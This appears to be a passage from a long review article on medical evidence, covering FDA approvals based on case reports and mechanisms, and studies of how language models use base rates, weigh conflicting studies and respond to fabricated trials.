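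Many gene editors have a part that can be changed to match a patient's mutation while the rest stays the same. Under the February draft, a developer could add a version for a mutation that no trial patient had, using laboratory tests of whether it edits the right place and no others. Patients with other mutations in the same gene become the reference class, grouped because of the shared mechanism. The FDA followed this on 27 October with a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026). Jensen's *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies* (2026) describes the plan as a route to approval for therapies that help different subsets of patients with the same disease.

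Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support the aim of the FDA's plausible mechanism framework but worry about its limits. Their comment to the agency, Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), points out that the February draft covers diseases too rare for a trial, while FDA leaders have publicly discussed using the framework for common diseases as well. The reason for accepting evidence from a few cases is much weaker if thousands of patients are available to randomize.

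### An approval based on case reports

On 10 March 2026 the FDA approved leucovorin, a decades-old form of folate, for a genetic disease that keeps folate out of the brain. The disease affects fewer than one person in a million and causes seizures and severe developmental delay. No one had run a clinical trial. The FDA relied on a systematic review of the literature, including case reports, and on evidence of how the drug works.

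Fierce Pharma's *FDA approves leucovorin for ultrarare cerebral folate deficiency subset without clinical trial* (2026) reports that the FDA found 46 treated patients. Of the 27 who took only oral leucovorin, 24 (89%) improved and the other three stayed the same or stopped getting worse, whereas untreated patients usually deteriorate.

An 89% improvement rate is a dramatic effect by the standard of Glasziou and colleagues if fewer than about 9% of untreated patients would have improved over a similar period. Doctors may have left failures unpublished. If there were one unpublished failure for each of the 27 published patients, the improvement rate would be 44%, and the untreated rate would have to be below 4.4%. A rate that low is plausible for a disease that gets steadily worse. A more serious weakness is that "improved" covered seizures, movement, communication and behaviour, and the doctors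 and parents judging these knew about the treatment.

Folate levels in the fluid around the brain also returned to normal in 80% of patients. This measurement is objective, but it is a surrogate, like the extra heartbeats in the arrhythmia trial. It deserves more trust than the heartbeat counts did because lack of folate is a known cause of this disease.

The approval was much narrower than officials had suggested. When the FDA began the process in September 2025, it presented leucovorin as a treatment for autism symptoms, and its commissioner spoke of helping hundreds of thousands of children. Reviewers later limited the approval to the genetic disease, where the data were best and the effects largest. Many children with autism improve in some way over time, so a child's improvement on the drug is much weaker evidence in autism than in the genetic disease. Prescriptions for children aged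 5 to 17 nevertheless rose by 71% in about 11 weeks after the September event, according to Fierce Pharma.

Critics fear that the exception will spread. *Experts raise concerns over lower evidentiary standard for FDA's leucovorin approval* (Craven, 2026) reports a warning in a medical journal that the decision "may come to haunt the FDA". An official replied in the March announcement that the agency had kept the same standards.

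A gene therapy for Huntington's disease shows how unsettled the boundary is. The disease has a single known genetic cause but progresses over years, so the therapy's maker, uniQure, had to compare treated patients with records of untreated ones. In December 2024 uniQure announced that the FDA had agreed this comparison could support an application, but the agency withdrew its agreement in November 2025. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* has since reported that there was another reversal and that uniQure plans to apply.

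### When medicine lets direct observation prevail

Doctors and regulators allow observations of individual patients to outweigh aggregate evidence, or to replace it, in these situations:

- The outcome is very rare without the treatment, common with it and follows soon after. A ratio above about 10 is a reasonable guide.
- The patient has tried the treatment and a placebo several times in random order without knowing which was which.
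- The question is how this patient will react to a drug that has already affected them, and there is good reason to blame the drug for the first reaction.
- A case suggests a serious harm that trials were too small or too short to detect. This can justify stopping a drug, but not an estimate of how common the harm is.
- The doctor knows a checkable fact about the patient that the average leaves out and that clearly changes the effect.
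- The disease is too rare for a trial, its cause and untreated course are well known, and treated patients do far better than that course would predict.

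## 2023 to 2026: Do language models use base rates?

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have tested positive for a disease and asks whether they have it. If they add that the disease affects one person in 1,000 and that 5% of healthy people test positive, the chatbot only has to use the base rate it was given. If they name the disease but give no figures, the chatbot also has to recall how common the disease is. If they take the diagnosis for granted and ask how to break the news to their family, the chatbot must first notice that a base rate matters.

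By late 2026, the best language models rarely make mistakes when using a stated base rate. The evidence on recall is more mixed and mostly comes from older or smaller models. Researchers have barely begun to test noticing.

### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

In an early study, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could recall base rates and use them. They gave it each of five short cases 100 times. The cases came from a survey that 553 clinicians had answered in 2018 and 2019. Four described a patient without giving a base rate, and the fifth was a statistics question about a hypothetical test. The table gives the median estimates, in percent.

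| Case | Before the test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After a positive result: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42 | 72 | 80 | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3 | 1 | 5 | 3–9 | 8 | 50 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 1–4 | 3 | 10 | 2–11 | 69 | 70 |
| Urinary infection | 0–1 | 26 | 20 | 0–8 | 90 | 80 |
| Hypothetical test | – | – | – | 2 | 2 | 95 |

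In all five cases, GPT-4 had a smaller average error than the clinicians before testing and after negative results, partly because its answers varied less. For urinary infection before testing, its median was further from the truth than the clinicians' median, but some clinicians were so far off that their average error was still larger. After positive results, GPT-4 did better than the clinicians in two cases, about the same in two and worse in one.

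The heart case shows that a good base rate isn't enough. GPT-4's estimate started at 3%, within the reference range, and rose to 69% after a positive test. That increase requires a likelihood ratio of about 72, but the reference ranges suggest a ratio of 2 or 3. A ratio of 3 would have raised the estimate to only about 8%. GPT-4 may have treated the test as far more reliable than it is, or it may have ignored its own starting figure. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't collect GPT-4's likelihood estimates. For pneumonia, GPT-4 started with too high an estimate and then adjusted it too much.

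### When the prompt states the base rate

GPT-4 almost always gave the right answer to the hypothetical question, the only one of the five that supplied the base rate. Another study of GPT-4 had a similar result. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes how Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier had the model answer as 500 imaginary clinicians. On a question about a screening test, its accuracy was 94% when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare. It did much worse on the study's nine other biases. For example, it recommended a lung operation in 75% of answers when given survival rates, but in 12% when given the equivalent death rates.

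Studies disagree about whether GPT-4 neglects base rates. *CogBias* (2026), which introduces a set of bias tests for language models, cites a 2024 paper by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. The type of problem may explain some of the disagreement. A screening question gives all the numbers needed for a standard formula, while a personality sketch leaves the reader to judge how strongly the description favors one answer.

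Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used one of these sketches. They put sixteen classic questions to twelve models from 2022 to 2024, 100 times each. Ten of the questions concerned beliefs, including Kahneman and Tversky's problem about Jack, who may be an engineer or a lawyer. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave rational answers about Jack every time. Claude 3 Opus never did, although only 10% of its answers matched the typical human error. (The Linda problem, in which people rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", was a separate question about a different error. All four models got it right every time.)

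The version with Jack was easier than the original in one respect. Kahneman and Tversky gave the two base rates to different groups of people, but Bini and colleagues put both in one prompt with the same description of Jack, so the change in base rate was hard to overlook. A model could also pass this check by answering 70% and 30% without considering Jack's hobbies, because the odds for those answers differ by exactly the factor of 5.44 that Bayes' rule requires. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model can combine a base rate with a description.

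Newer and larger models did much better on the ten belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

A forecasting task in the same study exposed a weakness that the classic questions had missed. Models saw a chart of 40 values that varied around an average of zero and had to predict later ones. The best forecast s steps ahead is

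forecast = ρˢ × latest value

where ρ measures how much of a deviation carries over to the next step. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 20 for the next step and about 0.5 for five steps ahead. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.8 will forecast 40 and 16, because they give the latest observation too much weight and underestimate regression to the mean.

The three large models that could read charts made roughly correct forecasts one step ahead. When forecasting five steps ahead, they overestimated how long deviations would last, as people do. Their one-step forecasts became less accurate when the prompt gave the general form of the process but not the value of ρ.

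### Memorized answers

The problems about Jack, Linda and the positive test have appeared in textbooks and on websites for decades, and the models almost certainly trained on the solutions. A model that answers correctly might therefore be reproducing a memorized solution.

Simple memorization can't explain all of the results. A model that had only learned the answer "2%" would fail when the disease became more common, but GPT-4 was equally accurate at both prevalences in Wang and Redelmeier's study. It had at least learned a method, though it may have applied that method only when a question looked like a textbook problem.

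The best evidence against this comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which introduces ProteinWorld, an environment where a model has to identify a fictional protein from the results of fictional experiments. Each game has new names and randomly chosen probabilities, so no earlier text contains the answer. The model receives prior probabilities for the possible proteins, chooses experiments and updates the probabilities after each result. The researchers compare its probabilities with the exact result of Bayes' rule for the same evidence.

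Models that answered immediately generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, calculated the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In a harder version, where no simple formula gives the answer and approximating it requires simulation, models that could write and run code came close to the right answer.

ProteinWorld is a much stronger test than Jack or Linda. Its results, along with frontier models' near-perfect scores on simple inference from tables (covered in a later section), indicate that difficulty with the arithmetic, which accounts for part of people's neglect of base rates, is no longer a serious obstacle for the best models. But ProteinWorld supplies the prior and makes clear that the model should update it.

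### Base rates in words

People often tell a model roughly what is common without giving a number. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, tested the effect of this on 322 cases from a radiology journal's monthly quiz. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each patient's history and a written description of the images, and counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's top three.

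With no context, the model got 64.9% of cases right. When it was told that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases are more likely, it got 70.2%. When it was told that the patient had come to a primary care clinic, it got 59.9%. In one case, it first suggested pelvic inflammatory disease, a common condition. After it was told that the case came from a quiz, it switched to the correct answer, a rare infection called actinomycosis.

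The model was right to change its answers in the primary care version, because common diseases are more likely in a clinic. Its score fell only because the prompt was false. The quiz cases were all public and may have been in its training data, but a model that only remembered the answers would have given the same ones in all three versions. The changes were modest, with 17 more correct cases under the quiz prompt and 16 fewer under the clinic prompt, and the researchers ran each prompt only once.

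The study also can't show whether the answers changed by the right amount, because "more likely" has no exact value. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) uses numbers instead. It gives models an artificial prior risk of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% for the same patient and measures how far the next prediction moves. Some movement is correct. If the patient's current symptoms have a likelihood ratio of 4, a prior of 10% should lead to a prediction of 31%, and a prior of 90% to one of 97%. A model that gives the same prediction in both cases isn't using the prior, but it also shouldn't just repeat the prior, because the symptoms are evidence too.

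### Frequency in text and frequency in the population

When nobody states the base rate, a model has to rely on what it learned in training. Training teaches it which words tend to follow which others, and so how often people write about a disease in a given context. How many people have the disease is a different quantity:

mentions in text = number of cases × mentions per case

Suppose a common condition affects 1,000 people in a million, and one case in 10,000 leads to a written account. A rare condition affects one person in a million, but doctors write up half of the cases. The rare condition will have five times as many accounts, although the common one affects 1,000 times as many people. Large collections of medical text are subject to the same selection that makes the three coughs in the first section a poor guide to the drug's side effects.

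*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) measured part of this gap using medical abbreviations. Models understood an abbreviation better when their training text paired it with its meaning more often, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.72. But frequency in that text didn't necessarily match frequency in hospital notes. Doctors write "AVSS" for a patient with no fever and stable vital signs, yet two large collections of training text never paired the abbreviation with its meaning. Every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong.

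Training text also includes prevalence figures, so a model can learn that a disease affects one person in 40,000 as it learns any other fact. Applying that fact to a patient is harder. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the records of 660 hospital patients. Doctors had determined that 43% had sepsis, 16% an abnormal heart rhythm and 11% heart failure.

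Gao and colleagues asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, whether each patient had a given condition, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. They used the probability that the next word would be "A" to estimate the patient's risk. This estimate was between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient. Given one patient with the condition and one without, it would be higher for the patient with the condition about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Asking the models to state a percentage raised this only to 51%.

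The stated percentages were also unstable. Llama's estimates for heart failure were off by 77 percentage points on average, but by only 1 point when the researchers added the patient's sex to the description. The 1-point error doesn't mean the model could identify the right patients, because assigning every patient an 11% risk would also match the overall rate.

The models did contain useful information. Gao and colleagues trained a separate program on the models' internal representations of the patients, and for sepsis it performed almost as well as one trained directly on the medical records. That program, however, was trained with these patients' actual diagnoses, which also contained information about how common each condition was. Both language models are small or old by current standards, so their failure is weak evidence of what a frontier model would do, but it does show that the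 probability of the next word can't be used as the probability of a disease.

### Rare diseases

Models also do badly on rare diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the symptoms of 2,000 real patients with genetic diseases. Eight small open models ranked the right disease first in about 40% of cases when it affected at least one person in 100,000, but in at most 4.6% when it was rarer. Versions of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, scored 15.8 to 22.4% on the rarer diseases. A simple program that matches symptoms to disease profiles scored 25.6%, though its lead over DeepSeek could have been due to chance.

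One explanation is that models have read less about the rarest diseases. Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear about equally often in text and still found nearly the same gap between rarer and less rare ones, but they had too few suitable pairs to rule the explanation out.

These results don't show that the models ignore prevalence, and using it may even have lowered their scores. If a patient's symptoms fit two diseases equally well, the more common one is usually the better guess. But the collection behind this test has about four patients with the rarer diseases for every patient with a less rare one, because doctors publish unusual cases. A model that relied on prevalence in the population would guess wrong more often here than in a hospital. As with the radiology quiz, the right base rate is the one for the source of the cases, which here is medical journals.

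### Whether a model's own figures agree

A model can recall the wrong base rate and still reason correctly from it. Researchers can check this by asking the model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, then calculating whether the posterior follows from the other two.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They told the models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, and that one is a doctor and the other a nurse. GPT-4o typically gave a 73% chance that the man was the doctor, and Claude about 67%. The researchers then told the models that the man, or in other runs the woman, had recently performed surgery, and asked for a new estimate. They also asked the models to estimate what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.

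In at least 99% of runs, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies a 100% probability that whoever operated was the doctor. Claude always gave 100% when it had already stated the likelihoods, but its median answer was 95% when it had to estimate the posterior first. GPT-4o also tended to give a lower posterior than its own figures implied. The order of the questions affected people's answers too, but less.

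A gap of five points makes little practical difference, and 95% was arguably the better answer. Suppose Claude starts with a 33% chance that the woman is the doctor, half of doctors perform surgery, and 1% of nurses do something a colleague might describe as performing surgery. Learning that she performed surgery then raises the probability to 96%. The 0% was less reasonable, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

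Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to judge someone who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. Both models rated this person harshly, which the researchers call hypocrisy, since the models had used the same base rates themselves. The charge is partly unfair, because if nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certain to be doctors and the statement is false. The models' low accuracy ratings therefore fit the likelihoods they had given, but that doesn't explain why Claude also gave the statement the lowest possible fairness score every time.

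*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) calculates all three quantities from the probabilities that a model assigns to words, instead of asking the model for percentages. Its score is the correlation between the updates a model makes and those that Bayes' rule requires. A weakness of this score is that a model would get a perfect result if it always moved exactly half as far as it should.

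A model's stated probability might also have little to do with its decisions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability reflected everything the model had inferred about the diagnosis, also knowing its decision wouldn't improve predictions of whether the patient had the disease. Knowing the decision did improve them, so the models were using information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

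*MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) separated recall from calculation. A frontier model filled in a table of how often each symptom occurs in each disease, and an ordinary program then applied Bayes' rule to simulated patients. With tables from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, this worked better than letting the same model question the patient and make the diagnosis alone. The models could apparently supply information that they did not fully use in conversation. Some of the advantage may have come from the program's questions, since it always asked the one with the highest expected information.

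Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models given all the numbers could apply Bayes' rule exactly, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the MOBAYES result. More likely, a model talking to a patient doesn't set out the figures it has and update them after every answer.

### Noticing that a base rate is needed

Almost every test so far either supplies the base rate or asks for a probability, which hints that a base rate is needed. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a model brings up base rates unprompted. They trained four small open models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, then scored one model's written reasoning on seven habits, including whether it brought in a prior or base rate. That model did so more often after training, although the training hadn't directly rewarded it. The score shows only that the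 model mentioned a base rate, not that the base rate was the right one.

In one case that Rodman and colleagues used, the question described the patient as having a urinary infection, but the patient had only bacteria in the urine and no symptoms. Some clinicians recognised this. GPT-4 had the necessary information, but it apparently accepted the label and gave a 90% probability of infection after a positive test, when the reference range was 0 to 8%.

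General reminders don't seem to help much. When Bini and colleagues told their twelve models to think like a rational investor, the share of rational answers to the belief questions rose by only about 3 percentage points.

A good test of noticing would also need cases in which the population figure hardly matters, because a model that brought up prevalence in every answer would score well on Salimi and colleagues' measure. For example, if a patient's cough has repeatedly stopped when they stopped taking an ACE inhibitor and returned when they restarted it, telling them that only 8% of patients get a cough won't help them decide whether to take the next tablet.

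## 2024 to 2026: How models treat studies of unequal quality

A chatbot that searches the web or a medical database before answering may find a large trial, a small flawed one and a patient's blog post that all disagree. The evidence hierarchy is a rough guide to which deserves the most trust, but a model must notice how each study was done to follow it. Tests since 2024 suggest that models are much better at reporting what studies found than at judging how much to trust the findings. Models often accept weak studies uncritically, and many accept even a trial in which the treatment is a poison.

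### What makes a web page convincing to a model

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions that web pages answer differently, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages supporting each answer and took the most relevant passage from each page. This produced 238 questions and 2,208 passages for LLaMA-2 Chat, one of the models they tested.

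The researchers then gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told it to answer using only those passages. A passage's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gives the answer it supports. For example, if the researchers pair a passage with six opposing passages, once in each order, and the model gives that passage's answer in nine of the 12 trials, its win rate is 75%.

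To find out what affected the win rate, Wan and colleagues had another model edit the "yes" passages. Some edits added features that people treat as signs of credibility, such as scientific references or an objective tone. Others made the passage more relevant to the question, in one case only by adding an opening line that gave the question as the topic. The control edit added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Compared with the control, the credibility edits made little difference or lowered the win rate, while the relevance edits raised it substantially.

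An opening line that announces the topic contains no evidence, so it should not have changed any answers. Ignoring the references is easier to defend, because a reference added by an editing program gives no new information about aspartame, and the models couldn't look it up. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether these models would have noticed a real difference in quality, such as a trial of 5,000 people against one of 50. Some of the opposing passages also didn't actually disagree. For example, one passage about coral snakes described species in Africa, and the other described species in the United States.

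Wan and colleagues had left out web addresses and publication dates, which people often use to judge a page. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests models on conflicting claims with named sources. Models preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual source. So models respond to credibility when a label makes it obvious. But the label doesn't show how anyone tested the claim, and a government website can quote a weak study.

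### MedEvidence

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested more directly how models judge studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Cochrane is an international organisation whose volunteers review the evidence on treatments and often rate its certainty with GRADE.

The researchers chose reviews from 2014 to 2024 that cited at most 12 studies, all with at least an abstract in the medical database PubMed. Three annotators turned the reviews' main results into questions about whether an outcome was higher or lower with one treatment than with another. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". They kept a question only if studies with at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers.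 Models received the studies but not the review, and had to reach the review's conclusion.

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1. The best, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4% correctly. Random guessing would get 20%. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they were built from, and usually did worse. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage either.

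Models were more accurate when the Cochrane reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they often confused with "no difference".

All 24 models got one question wrong. It compared daily testing, which let people who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case at school keep attending, with ten days of isolation. The only trial found that the infection rate with daily testing was 0.96 times the rate with isolation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", but the interval is compatible with anything from 25% fewer infections with daily testing to 22% more, so the trial had not shown that the policies were equally safe.

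The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and test data for staff were missing from 24% of the isolation schools and 17% of the testing schools. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper, but its answer omitted both problems and gave the figure for symptomatic infections, when the question was about all infections.

DeepSeek V3's answers could also be too cautious. On a question about surgical drains, it cited disagreement between two trials and answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference. The answer key is open to some criticism, because annotators recorded "no difference" whenever a review reported "no significant difference", even though the confidence interval might be as wide as the one in the school trial. Some of the models' errors may therefore reflect the reviewers' choice of words.

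### Scepticism about weak studies

Polzak and colleagues conclude that, unlike human experts, the models lacked scepticism towards poor evidence. Their evidence includes a comparison in which DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on a question, read alone, supported the review's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study supported. If it misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing with the review, and the same misreading could also make its final answer wrong.

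The comparison with experts has a similar problem, because the experts' own conclusions are the answer key and the experts therefore score 100% by definition. A second team of reviewers would probably also disagree with the first more often when the evidence was weak.

The researchers also tested a second version of the prompt that told the models to be sceptical. It cast the model as a Cochrane reviewer, asked it to describe each study's design and participants, and included a table of the evidence hierarchy. Models still did worse when the evidence was less certain. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%.

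A table ranking study designs may have been the wrong kind of help because most of the sources were randomized trials. The table divides these only into good and low-quality trials, and doesn't explain how to tell them apart. The models also had to answer from their own summaries of the papers, which may have left out the details that mattered.

Newer models show a different weakness, often failing to favor the better-supported side when studies conflict. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3,602 questions with two to four abstracts each. In 780 of these, the abstracts contradicted one another and nothing in the study conditions explained why. Human reviewers had judged one side better supported, for example because it came from a randomized trial and the other from preliminary work. The models'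 main conclusions matched the reviewers' choice in only 4 to 34% of these cases, even after the researchers told them that the conflict was real and that they should choose. On the other kinds of question, the strongest models usually passed 85 to 95% of the time.

An automated analysis attributed 69% of the failures to a refusal to commit to a main conclusion. In MedEvidence, by contrast, models committed too readily. The difference in format may explain some of this contrast, since MedEvidence made models pick one of five labels, while Zhang and colleagues asked for a written conclusion, which leaves more room to hedge. But in either format, a model that weighed the studies well would be firm when one side was much stronger and tentative when the evidence was thin.

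Hedging was not always a mistake, though. One question was about how ANP, a heart hormone, affects the kidney enzyme renin. Some of the rat studies reported that ANP stimulates renin and others that it inhibits it, and the reviewers chose inhibition. A careful reader with only the abstracts might reasonably have declined to choose, so the scores probably somewhat understate the models' ability.

Researchers have also asked models to grade evidence. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, found that GPT-5 chose the right one of five quality levels for 38.8% of Cochrane questions. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, found that the grades stated by 22 open models were no better than chance. A simple program that read the models' internal activity did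 better, telling a claim with a particular grade from one without it about 72% of the time, largely from the claims' wording.

These results are weak evidence about how models weigh studies, because the models saw only a question or a claim and not the studies behind it. In Tayebi Arasteh's data, 96% of the graded claims came from single trials and were graded by the trial's risk of bias relative to other trials. A sentence reporting a trial's findings rarely shows how well the trial was run.

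### Remembering or finding the review

A model can also reach a review's conclusion without weighing any studies, if the conclusion was in its training data or it finds the review. GPT-5 answered 68% of Wang and Chen's Cochrane questions correctly without any documents. Its accuracy rose from 59% for the least-cited reviews to 79% for the most-cited ones, as one would expect if its training data contained more about the most-cited reviews.

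*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) measured how much models' conclusions improve when the models receive abstracts of the underlying studies. Models wrote the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, and a panel of three models, one of which was also being tested, scored them from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.90 with only the title and instructions to work through the question in steps, and 3.16 with the abstracts of all the included studies. Gemma 27B, a smaller model, gained more from the abstracts, rising from 1.77 to 2.58. The highest score for any model was 3.17, which Gemini reached with abstracts found by a search.

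Models that search for evidence themselves may find the answer already published. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) contains 65 questions based on 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open models searched PubMed and a similar database, then reported the effect, its size, the certainty of the evidence and any harms. Another model graded the answers and deducted points for faults such as overstating the certainty of the evidence. An automatic check of the search records penalised invented citations.

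The four models averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. They retrieved the review itself in 83 to 87% of runs, but on average only 4 to 6% of the papers it cited. The scores therefore mostly measure whether a model can find a review and report it accurately, although looking for the latest review is sensible and a doctor should do the same.

For 40 of the questions, Gumus also hid the Cochrane reviews and limited the search to papers published before the reviewers' own search.

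| Model | Score with the review available | Score with the review hidden | Runs that gave an answer, review hidden | Score in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nemotron-3.5-super | 0.88 | 0.57 | 39 of 40 | 0.58 |
| qwen3.8 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 31 of 40 | 0.56 |
| muse-glimmer | 0.88 | 0.43 | 27 of 40 | 0.64 |
| ornith-1.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 20 of 40 | 0.62 |

Poor weighing explains only part of the drop. Many runs ended without an answer because the model kept searching until it reached the message limit. When Gumus doubled the limit for three models on 24 of the questions, two of the models improved by about 0.29. The models probably couldn't have earned some of the points, because a review's pooled estimate can't always be worked out from earlier papers. In a sample of 17 failed answers, 10 rated the evidence as less certain than the review did, and those 10 accurately described the studies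 the model could see.

Even when models had read the review, 18% of their answers stated the effect more firmly than the certainty of the evidence allowed. A typical error was to write that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when low-certainty evidence supported only "may make little or no difference". The models had usually named an acceptable certainty level elsewhere in the same answer but didn't apply it to the sentence a reader is most likely to remember. Gumus drafted the grading scheme alone, and physicians have not yet checked it.

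### Trials of nonsense words and poisons

Models risk trusting good studies too little, but also trusting anything that resembles one too much. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from MedEvidence and replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports. The replacement was a made-up word such as "blirbex", a real but unrelated treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illegal substance such as mustard gas or heroin. The rest of each report, including the results, stayed the same.

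Nine models, among them GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". Without the trial reports, they chose "uncertain" more often for the replacements than for the real treatments, but with the reports they gave much the same answers for both. Up to 80% of the responses about toxic substances showed no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong.

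Some models noticed the problem but explained it away. One response suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Instructions to be sceptical helped a little, but even then no model's average rate of choosing "uncertain" was more than 13 percentage points higher for the replacements than for the real treatments. When Mo and colleagues explicitly warned two small models that the evidence was implausible or dangerous, the models showed more awareness of the problem but still tended to follow the trials.

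The questions began with words like "given these studies", so a model could reasonably have thought it was being asked to report what the studies found. On that reading, "higher" is a correct answer even for heroin. Mo and colleagues agree that models should usually stick to the documents they receive. But a model can report a result and add that it can't be right, as a doctor would.

The models' mistake was to treat mustard gas much like blirbex. Accepting the trials of blirbex was reasonable, because new drugs have unfamiliar names and a reader who has never heard of blirbex has no particular reason to doubt that it works.

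In a related test, Ha and colleagues reversed the findings in every abstract. All seven models wrote up the false findings, and their scores fell to about 1 out of 5, lower than with the title alone. This is less clearly a failure, because if eleven abstracts agree that a drug doesn't work, a reader should probably believe them over a vague memory that it does. A model that didn't do so couldn't learn from new trials.

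### Why a trial's format is not enough

Bayes' rule shows what the models got wrong about mustard gas. Suppose trials find a benefit for 80% of treatments that work and 5% of treatments that don't. A positive trial has a likelihood ratio of 16. If a new drug had a 10% chance of working before the trial, a positive result raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%. If mustard gas had a one-in-a-million chance of helping, the same result raises that probability to about 16 in a million. A model that is equally confident in both cases is neglecting the prior, much as people do when they take the witness's word in the cab problem.

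Even that calculation is too favorable, because it assumes the trial took place. No hospital would give patients mustard gas to treat their blood pressure, so a forged or garbled document is a much more likely explanation than a real benefit. Randomization can't protect a reader against a false report, and it didn't make up for the missing test results in the school trial either.

Dismissing every surprising trial would be just as bad. A model that trusted the medical opinion of 1989 over the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial would have kept recommending encainide and flecainide. But that trial contradicted a belief nobody had properly tested. A great deal of evidence supports the belief that mustard gas is poisonous, and a few pages formatted as a trial report should hardly affect it.

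## 2026: Vivid cases and repeated anecdotes as influences on models

People often let one patient's story outweigh a trial that already included that patient. Studies published in 2026 looked for similar effects in language models. The largest measured how much money a model would give to a named child, rather than its estimate of how common something is. Smaller studies came closer to measuring models' beliefs.

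### Help for a named child

In 1987 a toddler named Jessica McClure was trapped in a well for 58 hours, and Americans sent her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, point out that similar spending on preventive health care for children could save hundreds of lives. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to help a specific person than to help people described only by a number.

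Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes: the vividness of the story, the certainty that the victim will die without help, the timing of the decision (before or after the accident), and the share of the people at risk who can be saved. The share mattered most. For example, 120 deaths in a plane crash that kills everyone on board are all of the people at risk, but 120 deaths a year are a tiny fraction of the people who fly.

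In a well-known 2007 experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people donated more after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, than after reading figures on food shortages. But a 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley found only a small effect, and a large 2023 replication by Maier, Wong and Feldman found none when the donations were hypothetical.

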